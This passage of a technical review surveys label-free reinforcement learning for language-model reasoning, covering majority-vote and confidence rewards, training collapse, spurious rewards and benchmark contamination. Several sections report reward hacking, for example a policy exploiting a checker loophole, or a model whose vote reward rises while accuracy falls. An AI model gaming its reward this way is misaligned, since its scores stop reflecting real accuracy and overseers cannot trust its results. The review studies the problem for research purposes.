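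Two updates from true answers don't agree perfectly if they come from different questions. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the cosine between two such updates was 0.61, and the cosine between a vote update and a true update was 0.60. After correcting for the noise from sampling questions, Wilson and colleagues estimate that the cosine between vote and true updates is 1, within the margin of error, on all five models they tested, including two Llama models.

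This comparison leaves out questions on which the responses were all right or all wrong, because rewards based on true answers give no gradient there. Rewards based on votes still give one, and when all the responses were wrong, it can only reinforce a wrong answer. When the researchers included these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the estimated cosine stayed near 1, but the misdirection within a batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

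### Random errors and errors with a pattern

The theory makes a prediction about deliberately corrupted rewards. Suppose each true reward r, which is 0 or 1, flips with probability ε. Its expected value becomes

(1 − ε) r + ε (1 − r) = (1 − 2ε) r + ε

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant ε, so the average update is the true one multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 20% of rewards flipped, the average update points in the same direction as the true one but is 60% as long.

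Wilson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version, they flipped rewards at random. In another, they flipped about the same number according to length, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The cosines below are corrected for noise, which can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the true update |
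|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 9.8% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Flips by length | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Answer of one random sample | 18.9% | 0.96 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | – | 0.97 |

The length rule's errors push the model in the same direction on every question, so they add up. At 31%, the update points slightly away from the true one. Self-certainty also has a consistent bias towards confident writing, whatever the question. Its adjusted cosine was at least 0.94 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 and 0.79 on the two Llama models, which may help explain why confidence rewards have worked less well on Llama.

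*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) similarly concludes from 58 studies of faulty rewards that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one experiment, a checker wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

The survey also shows that random errors can be harmful. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards on 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. An update that points in the right direction on average can still be too noisy for a particular model and training set-up.

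### Where the two rewards part

Training on votes and training on true answers can produce different final models, even if each update from votes points in nearly the right direction. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems in the same order, once with votes and once with true answers. They used 256 questions per step and tested on MATH-500, which had almost no overlap with the training problems.

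By step 20, single-try accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. But maj@64 rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with true answers. Training on votes therefore made the model much more likely to give its most common answer on the first try, but made that answer correct only slightly more often. It did not reproduce the large rise in maj@64 that TTRL achieved by training on the test questions.

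Some of the preferred answers did improve. The base model's vote was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems, and training with votes corrected 13 of them (20%). Chance differences between samples would correct about 7%. Since the model never trained on these problems, the corrections must have come from what it learned on other problems.

Larger batches did not clearly close the gap. With 512 questions per step, training on true answers still gave a higher maj@64 on the hardest problems at step 10 (58.2% compared with 54.5%), though the difference could be due to chance. Errors may instead build up over time. The average cosine between the errors of different steps was 0.03, which is small but well above the 0.001 for a random reward. Over nine steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The researchers have not shown that this accumulation causes the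 gap.

The model also has to keep generating new majority-vote labels as it learns. At step 20, the base model's labels were almost as accurate as the current model's (33% correct compared with 35%), but they produced only 63% of the true update, while the current model's labels produced 98%.

The training evidence comes from one model trained for 26 steps, with two runs for each reward. The gradient measurements cover more models but do not include the Adam optimiser's rescaling of updates. He et al. found that accuracy under self-generated rewards eventually falls, and these runs are too short to show whether the account still holds at that point.

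The account also fits TTRL's results on the AIME less well than those on larger datasets. The AIME has only 30 questions, and Zuo and colleagues trained on them 80 times. In a batch of 16, a question's own gradient accounted for 26% of the change in its output on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so there may be too few other questions to outweigh the effect of a wrong label. Wilson and colleagues themselves expect errors to accumulate when training repeats the same questions.

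The researchers also predict that voting will fail where a model makes the same mistake on many questions, as with widely held misconceptions. Suppose a model often leaves out negative solutions to quadratic equations. Voting would reward this omission on many questions, and the errors would add up as they did with the length rule, even with a larger batch. The researchers have not yet tested this prediction by training a model on such questions.

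## Why self-generated rewards collapse, and how much outside checking prevents it

Most runs in the previous section were short, or the researchers kept the best checkpoint. If training on a self-generated reward continues long enough, the reward keeps rising while real accuracy falls, which researchers call collapse. He et al. studied collapse in March 2026 with five rewards and 11 models. They also proved that majority-vote training locks in the model's first majority answer, which explains why the model becomes more certain but not why it gets worse.

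### What the theorem proves

Take a single prompt, and let p be the probability that the current policy gives the majority answer. If one training step could reach its ideal result, the tilt formula would give that answer a new probability of

p* = p · exp(1/β) / [p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p]

This multiplies the answer's odds by exp(1/β). A real step covers only a fraction η of the distance:

new p = p + η (p* − p)

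The theorem states that p converges to 1 under two assumptions:

- The same answer wins every vote.
- The fraction η never falls below some fixed positive value.

In the limit, every response gives the answer that won the first vote, and the chains of reasoning that lead to it keep their relative probabilities. The main statement of the theorem assumes only that p rises at every step, which is too weak because p could keep rising without ever passing 0.8. The proof uses the stronger assumption given here.

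In the three-answer problem with β = 1, three ideal steps raise the probability of the wrong answer, B, from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.88 and then 0.95. The probability of the correct answer, A, falls from 0.30 to below 0.03. If B were correct, the same steps would raise accuracy to 95% without any labels.

With the same reward and β, B stopped at 0.73 in the earlier table, where the penalty was for drift from the original model. In the theorem, the penalty is only for drift from the policy just before each step, so nothing holds the policy near its starting point. Most of the team's training runs had no drift penalty. The rest used β = 0.005, and exp(1/0.005) is so large that even a penalty tied to the original model would leave almost all the probability on the majority answer.

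To test the theorem, He and colleagues trained on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. Within 50 steps, the majority answer's share rose from between 7% and 15% to about 99%, and the majority answer never changed. Their ordinary runs used only eight samples per vote, which makes the first assumption less likely to hold. On the three-answer problem, a vote among eight samples picks B about 68% of the time and A about 23%.

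### From certainty to collapse

On its own, the theorem predicts that accuracy levels off. Suppose the initial majority answer is correct on 60% of the training problems. If the majority answers never change, single-try accuracy on those problems rises to 60% and stays there.

In the main experiments, the team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 competition problems and tested it on the AIME and the AMC, an easier competition in the same series. This time, accuracy fell after the early gains described at the start. Gupta and Joshi cite one majority-vote run in which the share of correct rewards dropped from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps. Sharpening alone would cause part of that drop, because the lucky hits that Zuo and colleagues described disappear as the responses start to agree, but it would not lower accuracy on the benchmarks.

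The theorem also assumes repeated votes on the same problem. With 64 problems per step, a run on 17,000 problems returns to each one only about every 266 steps. But runs with 32 samples per problem collapsed within 180 steps, and runs with 16 samples within 220, before any problem had come up twice. The collapse must therefore come from the weights that all the problems share.

In another experiment, the researchers held one vote on each of 1,024 problems, then made 1,024 updates using those fixed rewards. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on all three test competitions dropped to zero.

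When a model is rewarded by majority vote, any habit that makes its samples agree earns a reward, even if the answers are wrong. If the model ended every response with the answer 1, every vote would be unanimous and nearly every answer would be wrong. Each vote covers only one problem, so it cannot detect that the model gives the same answer to all of them. Shafayat and colleagues described reward hacking in majority-vote training in 2025. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, accuracy during training fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

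### How the failures differ

He and colleagues found three kinds of failure in mathematics:

- **Slow decline.** Majority voting and self-certainty lost accuracy most gradually.
- **Ever shorter answers.** This happened when the reward was the probability of the whole response.
- **Repetition.** The two entropy rewards average over tokens, so a model can raise its score by adding text that is easy to predict.

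They expected averaging over tokens to reduce the pull towards short answers, but a June 2026 study of code reasoning casts doubt on that. All four confidence rewards that Jin and colleagues tested average over tokens, yet responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. With real test cases as the reward, responses stayed at about 5,300 tokens. The number of words typical of reasoning also fell by more than half under the confidence rewards.

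In a separate set of runs, three of the four rewards had the opposite effect when the model drew 16 samples per prompt. Responses grew to about 8,000 tokens, close to the limit, and became almost deterministic. The main runs also used 16 samples, and the researchers do not explain why the results differed.

The code study did not include majority voting, because it is hard to count how many programs agree without running them.

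In these experiments, training on self-certainty raised the model's confidence in both correct and incorrect programs, so confidence became a less reliable guide to which programs were correct.

The damage is partly reversible. The researchers trained the self-certainty models for another 40 steps using GRPO on real tests. Starting from step 50 of self-certainty training, accuracy recovered to 15.1%, about the same as the 15.4% from GRPO alone. Starting from step 105, it reached only 12.0%. Models trained on token entropy recovered better, reaching 14.8% from step 105. An early label-free stage therefore did little harm, but it didn't improve the final result.

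### Why small training sets stay stable

He et al. also trained the same base model on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. Across three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

The researchers suggest that the model memorises answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 after training on 32 problems and about twice that after training on 512, though a factor of two seems small for such different outcomes.

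Another possible explanation is that GRPO stops training the model once its responses to each problem agree, because all the advantages are then zero. With only 32 problems, all used at every step, the responses soon agree. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which they still disagree. The majority-vote reward quickly approached 1 in the runs with 32 problems, which fits this explanation.

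Training directly on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC was also stable and improved accuracy on the AIME as well. The team therefore recommends self-generated rewards for training on a small set of test questions. But in the code study, Jin and colleagues trained on 279 LiveCodeBench problems, and the responses collapsed at around step 70, later than in the main runs. Accuracy with self-certainty fell from 16% to 10%. The two results don't contradict each other, because the code set is larger than the stable ones in mathematics and the rewards were different.

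### Wrong votes can repair other problems

In several of the team's own experiments, training on problems where the majority answer was wrong did not make the model worse, though it would have if each prompt stood alone.

They first trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, for 100 passes. The reward was the response's average log-probability, not a majority vote, so this isn't a direct test of the theorem. Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct on only three of the 25 problems, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the two problems it corrected, the sample with the highest reward was usually right, even though the greedy answer had been wrong. So far, training seems to amplify what the model already preferred.

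The researchers then trained the model separately on each of six problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. The model's greedy answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. Its answers to the same two problems had also become correct in the first experiment, so the model already leaned towards the right answers there, and a general increase in confidence may have been enough to change its greedy answers.

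A third experiment used 32 problems chosen because the base model's majority answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its samples. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answer, but accuracy on the AIME and the AMC still rose. Some of that gain may come from better formatting.

TTRL provides the strongest evidence against the one-prompt picture. Under the theorem, single-try accuracy after training cannot exceed the accuracy of the base model's majority answers. After TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 68.1% on a single try, while a vote among 1,024 samples from the base model reached 50.8%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 48.9% and 37.3%. He and colleagues say the benchmark was the 2024 AIME, which may be a mistake, because Zuo and colleagues reported only 40.2% on that benchmark for the larger model. The comparison still shows that training turned many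 wrong majorities into right ones.

Updates to the shared weights can therefore correct majority answers as well as corrupt them. Wilson and colleagues use batch gradients to explain why corrections can outweigh the damage early in training, but nobody has yet shown what changes this later.

### Using collapse to choose a model

Models differ greatly in how long they train before failing. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while the model DeepSeek distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. He and colleagues suggest predicting which models will gain most from RLVR by using the "model collapse step", the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards are correct.

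Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later under self-generated rewards tended to gain more on the 2024 AIME from training on true answers (RLVR). The number of steps before collapse predicted this gain better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. With settings that speed up collapse, the seven models lasted 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. The researchers estimate that this collapse test needs about 1.2 billion generated tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for RLVR runs on all seven models.

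Three of the models collapsed almost immediately and four lasted much longer, so the correlation may mostly reflect the gap between these two groups. Qwen3-1.7B-Base also outlasted the larger Qwen3-4B-Base, so a later collapse does not simply mean a more capable model.

The test requires labels, although the researchers describe it as label-free, because they define a correct reward by comparing it with the reward the true answer would give. Anyone without labels would need another sign of collapse, such as a vote reward that reaches its maximum.

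### What delays collapse

For majority voting, the most stable settings were eight samples per problem, a temperature of 1 and a single update for each batch of responses. When the team split each batch into 64 small updates, the policy changed while the rewards stayed the same, and the model collapsed within 20 steps. The drift penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Training with the best settings reached roughly 1,000 steps, which is only about four passes through the data.

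Other methods change the reward. Co-Reward takes the majority answer to a reworded version of a question and uses it as the label for the original. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared Co-Reward with plain majority voting on three models. Co-Reward averaged 2.1 points higher on Qwen3-1.7B-Base but slightly lower on the other two. If a misconception leads the model to the same majority answer on both versions of a question, Co-Reward will still reward that wrong answer.

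Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, found that a drop in the variation of response length is a warning sign of collapse that needs no labels. They trained models to raise pass@k. When rewards came from true answers, the standard deviation of response length stayed between 800 and 1,500 tokens. When rewards came from majority votes, it fell to between 400 and 650, and pass@k dropped afterwards. Their method therefore gives a small bonus to majority-answer responses of unusual length, but only on problems where most samples agree.

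Average accuracy can be a poor warning sign of collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of majority-vote training in which three models together lost 21.6% of problems and learned only 0.7%, while single-try accuracy stayed flat or rose.

After reviewing work published up to September 2026, they conclude that without an outside signal, stabilisers delay collapse but cannot correct a majority answer that is systematically wrong. Small training sets avoid collapse but limit what the model can learn from. The methods with better evidence of preventing collapse on larger datasets all use some outside information.

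### Checking the winner of the vote

In JURY-RL, the model answers each problem eight times, and software translates the problem and the most common answer into Lean. If the software finds a proof that the answer is correct, responses with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. This takes only one check per problem.

If the check fails, the answer may be wrong, or the proof may be too hard to find. Giving every response 0 would teach the model nothing, so Chen and colleagues instead favour the most common of the remaining answers. Suppose B fails the check in the earlier group of 16, which had five correct A's, eight B's and three C's. With their settings, each A gets an advantage of about +1.15, each B −0.05 and each C −1.77, whereas ordinary voting gave each A −1 and each B +1.

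The rule works well here because the correct answer came second. If the majority answer is correct but the software can't prove it, the same rule promotes a wrong answer. The check misses about 12% of correct answers. It also accepts some wrong ones because the translation into Lean can go wrong, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepts are correct.

The team trained three models on the 7,500 MATH training problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over nine benchmarks in mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge.

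| Model | Before training | Votes | Votes with proof check | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.95 | 32.64 | 35.40 | 35.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.01 | 30.92 | 31.85 | 31.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.48 | 41.42 | 43.90 | 43.90 |

Training with true answers and training with the proof check tied overall on Qwen2.5-7B, but their scores differed by benchmark. True answers gave higher scores on the 2024 AIME (18.3% vs. 13.8%) and the 2025 AIME (11.3% vs. 7.5%). The proof check made up the difference mainly on MMLU-Pro (50.0% vs. 45.1%).

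Accuracy on held-out MATH problems rose steadily with the proof check but collapsed with the two confidence rewards. However, one of the team's comparisons suggests that results vary a lot between runs. It tested a variant that rewarded the majority answer even when the proof failed. According to the paper's formula, this variant gives the majority answer 1 and every other answer 0 whatever the check finds, just as plain voting does. Yet it averaged 34.16% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 41.42% for plain voting. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower score to the reinforcement of false majorities, but plain voting reinforces them too. Unless the two runs differed in some other way, the same method can vary by 7 points, which is more than the proof check's lead over voting on any of the three models. The proof check led on all three, so its advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

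### A few labels or an unreliable tool

Another way to add outside information is to provide true answers for some of the problems. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, doing this for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when a selection method chose the problems, but not when they were chosen at random.

A true answer changes the rewards only where the majority is wrong. Suppose the majority is wrong on 40% of problems. Labelling a random 20% of all problems would reduce the share with wrong labels to 32%. Using the same number of labels only on problems where the majority is wrong would reduce it to 20%. Nobody can identify those problems perfectly without knowing the answers, but even a rough guess at where the model is confidently wrong makes each label more useful.

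This does not make 20% a general threshold. Another study in the survey used a checker with a loophole that the policy could learn to exploit. Training still collapsed when a correct checker replaced the flawed one on every tenth step. Replacing it on every second step prevented collapse, but the policy kept producing the text that triggered the loophole.

Tools can help even when they are often wrong. In a third study, only 25% to 39% of the responses a tool-based checker accepted were correct, but using its verdicts to give some votes more weight still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every response that failed the check hurt performance.

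A calculation shows how both results are possible. Suppose 10% of responses are correct, and the tool accepts 60% of those but only 15% of the wrong ones. About 31% of the accepted responses are then correct, three times the original share, so giving accepted responses extra weight helps the right answer. But if the method discards everything the tool rejects, a group with two correct responses has a 16% chance of losing both.

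### Scoring by another model

Rewards based on votes or proofs need a definite final answer. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) avoids this requirement by rewarding a response for being probable under a model from another family. The method works for open-ended requests and requires no preference labels.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small base model, was trained and two stronger language models judged its responses to 805 requests. Counting ties as half a win, the trained model beat the base model 70.0% of the time when a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model had scored its training responses, 63.0% when Qwen2.5-0.5B had scored its own, and 55.8% when the scorer had random weights. Most of the gain therefore did not require a scorer from another model family.

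The scorer's ability also mattered. Among the scorers with trained weights, the smallest, a 270-million-parameter model from another family, did worst. The 4-billion-parameter scorer was larger than the model being trained and had already been instruction-tuned, so it added a good deal of outside information. Maximising this reward moves the model being trained towards the scorer's distribution, which makes the method close to distillation.

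The researchers saw no collapse, but they did not test long training. They report results for RENT, the earlier entropy method, but also say in their limitations that they did not run it, so that comparison is hard to use.

### When a model can check its own work

Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 4 and 3 can reach 97 with 25 × 4 − 3. The player has to search for this expression but can check it with two operations.

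He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 of these puzzles. After each attempt, a second prompt asked the same model whether the expression followed the rules and reached the target, and its verdict was the reward. Both models became more accurate than when they were rewarded for confidence. Around step 200, the share of correct verdicts dropped as the policy began to exploit the checker, but it recovered and stayed above 50%, and true accuracy kept rising.

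The researchers class this as an external reward because it relies on checking being easier than solving. But during self-verification the verdict came from the model being trained, as it does in a majority vote, and not from a calculator or program. Countdown differs in that a small model can check answers fairly reliably, so ease of checking may matter more than where the verdict comes from.

People still supplied the rules in the checking prompt, and the wording affected whether the base model learned. It learned only with the longer of two prompts, which listed each step and included an instruction not to look for a new solution. Qwen3-1.7B, which had already been post-trained, learned with both. It started above 60% accuracy and ended above 80%.

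In mathematics, where checking is harder, self-checking has helped less. Li and colleagues had one model answer problems and judge its own answers. When the votes were widely split, the answers it chose were more accurate than the majority answers, by just over 5 points at best. The advantage was close to zero when agreement was moderate or high. They therefore use the checker to choose labels only when agreement is low, and train it on problems where nearly all the samples agree. Averaged over six benchmarks, their full method beat TTRL by 9.8 points on a single try.

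None of these experiments varied the difficulty of the check and the identity of the checker separately, so the comparison is only suggestive. A model's judgement can also become less useful as the solutions it judges get better. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from weaker models, but only 17% of those from stronger ones. Countdown largely avoids this problem, because wrong answers are still easy to catch with arithmetic when they come from a stronger model.

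## When gains come from format, memorised tests or the choice of model

In many short runs, self-generated rewards improved benchmark scores almost as much as rewards based on correct answers. On some models, rewards assigned at random did too. A label-free method can therefore match RLVR on a benchmark without identifying correct answers. Such gains can come from behaviours the model already had, from test problems in its pretraining text, or from prompts that understated its ability before the RL training.

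### Rewards with no information about the answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same mathematics problems each time, changing only the reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The table shows the gain from each reward after 300 steps.

| Reward | Responses that score 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
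| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer among 64 samples | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | Those that match that answer, using only problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Each response with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with something inside an answer box | 13.8 |

Other models responded very differently. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B gained 13 to 34 points in every run. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained 15.5 points from true answers and at most 0.4 from any other reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained about 7 points in two of its six runs and lost 2 to 12 in the other four. The team also ran TTRL on ten models and again found strong gains on Qwen and often none elsewhere.

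Rewarding wrong answers may have helped because many were close to the right ones, so the rewarded reasoning was still mostly sound. The gains from random rewards are harder to explain. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so with random rewards the expected advantage is zero for both correct and incorrect responses. Yet accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points even when each response had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a reward.

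### Strengthening a habit the model already had

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, predicting the output itself because it could not run the code. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses containing code to 95.6%.

If the two accuracies had stayed the same, writing code more often would have raised the overall score by 10 points, to about 59%. So it accounts for perhaps half of the 21-point gain.

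To test whether code causes the higher accuracy, the team made models begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python." Without further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. Accuracy fell from 36.8% to 15.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 41.6% to 22.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

In another test, a response earned a reward only if it met the original condition and contained no Python. The format reward then no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. So training must have strengthened useful habits besides writing Python, such as avoiding repetition.

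#### Why noise would favour old habits

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule. After sampling a batch of responses, the software makes several small updates and compares each token's new probability with its old one. Once the probability has risen by more than 20%, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative one still pushes it down. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, it can only be pushed up. Random pushes cancel on average inside this range, so the net effect is to push probabilities back when they leave it.

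The upper clipping limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability. A token at 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 to pass it, which is impossible, so clipping can only push that token's probability up. A token at 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. According to Shao and colleagues, this difference favours whatever the model already tends to write. This helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose usual way of answering is also its more accurate one, but not a fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B, which wrote code in 98% of its responses even though it was right more often without it.

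When the team removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain. The test is imperfect because some runs without clipping still reached high accuracy, apparently by luck, and two of the three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth.

#### The dispute over clipping

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that clipping can't explain the gains directly. Clipping took effect less than 0.2% of the time in their runs, and they derive a bound on how much it can contribute to the update. They find that clipping lowers the policy's entropy, making its responses more predictable, but that lower entropy does not guarantee higher accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models, which suggests that the effect is not limited to Qwen-Math.

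*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports the link between clipping and entropy. With random rewards, entropy rose when the researchers removed the upper limit and kept the lower one. With true rewards, the same settings lowered entropy, because training suppressed incorrect reasoning.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on a much simpler problem, a choice between two actions with the same expected reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the standard policy-gradient method, did not. This result is consistent with Shao and colleagues' view that GRPO favours what a model already tends to do. But when Oertell and colleagues trained language models with random rewards, reasoning did not consistently improve and sometimes got worse. They attribute the reported gains to quirks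 of the algorithm and faults in evaluation.

Results also depend on the state of the model before training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied random rewards to versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in pretraining and tested them on synthetic grade-school problems. Early versions barely improved even with rewards based on true answers. Later versions improved only with those rewards. With versions from mid-training, a late stage of pretraining, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces conflicting results in this field to how well the model suits the task.

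It is unclear why random rewards work, but they contain no information about correctness, so the gains they produce are good evidence that the model already had the ability. They also make the gains from label-free methods weaker evidence that votes or confidence helped to find that ability.

### Test problems in the training text

Contamination occurs when a model's pretraining text includes problems it is later tested on. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the first part of a problem and asking them to continue. (This is a different team from the one that wrote *The Invisible Leash*.) One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then answered it correctly.

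The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60%. The LiveMathBench version is from May 2025.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.8% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
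| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |

Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the problems correctly, compared with 72.2% when given the full text. On LiveMathBench, it answered 2% of the shortened problems correctly.

The newer Qwen3 models also reproduced test problems, and the larger ones reproduced more of them. The post-trained Qwen3-8B completed only 5.8% of the MATH-500 problems exactly but still answered 21.4% of them. Post-training may therefore have made the model less likely to continue a question, rather than removing what it had memorised.

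Contamination is a particular problem for majority voting, because if a model has memorised the answer to a question, most of its samples will agree on it and the vote will work as well as an answer key. Two of TTRL's best-known results, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, are on benchmarks that this model has partly memorised.

Spurious rewards also helped less on newer problems. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, wrong and random rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME by 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, which came out after the model's training data ended, rewards not based on the true answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each test has only 30 problems, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

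#### Newly generated arithmetic

Wu, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions, so that no model could have seen the test problems. It builds the expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B once on five-step expressions and once on ten-step expressions, each time using 700 problems for training and 300 for validation.

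Exact answers had many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never have been earned. The researchers gave partial credit instead:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct answer, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 200, an answer of 200.5 scores about 0.75 and an answer of 201 scores about 0.50.

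With this reward, the model improved steadily and passed the best score among 16 samples from the untrained model. Random rewards and rewards for wrong majority answers gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and those gains mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. Rewarding every incorrect answer made performance collapse.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains why spurious rewards work on Qwen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this idea, proposing that training with these rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

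The arithmetic test doesn't fully establish that. Long decimal calculations differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new, and the true reward gave partial credit while the random one was all or nothing. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in well-known benchmark problems, which memorised answers cannot explain. But it stopped writing code when they retold the problems as different stories. The model may have memorised ways of solving familiar kinds of problem as well as particular answers.

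The test also did not include an ordinary majority-vote reward, so it does not show that voting fails on new problems. The self-questioning experiments of Chen and colleagues suggest that voting can work on them. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,096 newly generated three-digit multiplications. Accuracy was 79.1% before training, 82.6% after training with a format reward and 94.8% after training with majority votes. Most of the gain from majority-vote training can't come from formatting or a leaked test.

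### Boxes, repetition and prompts

A response can contain the right answer and still get no credit because the model left out the answer box or ran out of tokens before reaching it. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), about 40% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses on MATH-500 ended in repetition, compared with about 20% of the 7B model's and about 2% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's. This helps explain why TTRL shortened the 1.5B model's responses so much while raising their accuracy, and why learning to stop helps Qwen more than Llama.

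Prompts matter just as much. Each change below raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score without any training:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Adding one example to the prompt | 24.4 |
| Removing the official chat template | 21.6 |
| Using placeholder text as the prompt | 19.4 |
| Starting the response with the sentence about Python | 15.0 |

A chat template is the set of markers and instructions that normally surrounds a user's message. A base model has not been trained on conversations in that format. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it, while the difference for the post-trained version was only 1.4 points.

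*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that placeholder text in dummy Latin, used as a prompt, beat every existing prompt tested, including Qwen's default. Because the text has no mathematical content, a 19-point gain on this model is poor evidence of better reasoning.

The single example that raised MATH-500 accuracy to 75.4% when used in a prompt helped more when used as a training problem for RLVR, so prompting did not fully replace training.

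### The 2025 audit of baselines

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the scores that seven widely shared papers reported for their models before training. They compared each paper's score with the developer's official figure or with another group's standardised evaluation. The seven included three papers on confidence rewards, the study of training on one example, and *Spurious Rewards*.

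Most of the papers understated the starting score by a wide margin. In several cases, the reported score after training was lower than the original model's score in a better evaluation. The likely causes of the low starting scores included unsuitable answer formats, software that failed to extract answers, the wrong sampling temperature and token limits that were too short. Fixing these settings would have produced much of the reported gain without changing any weights.

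The audit compared published numbers and did not re-test the trained models, so it can't show how much of each gain was real. A better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too. But the audit does show that the papers had not ruled out the simpler explanation.

#### A worked example

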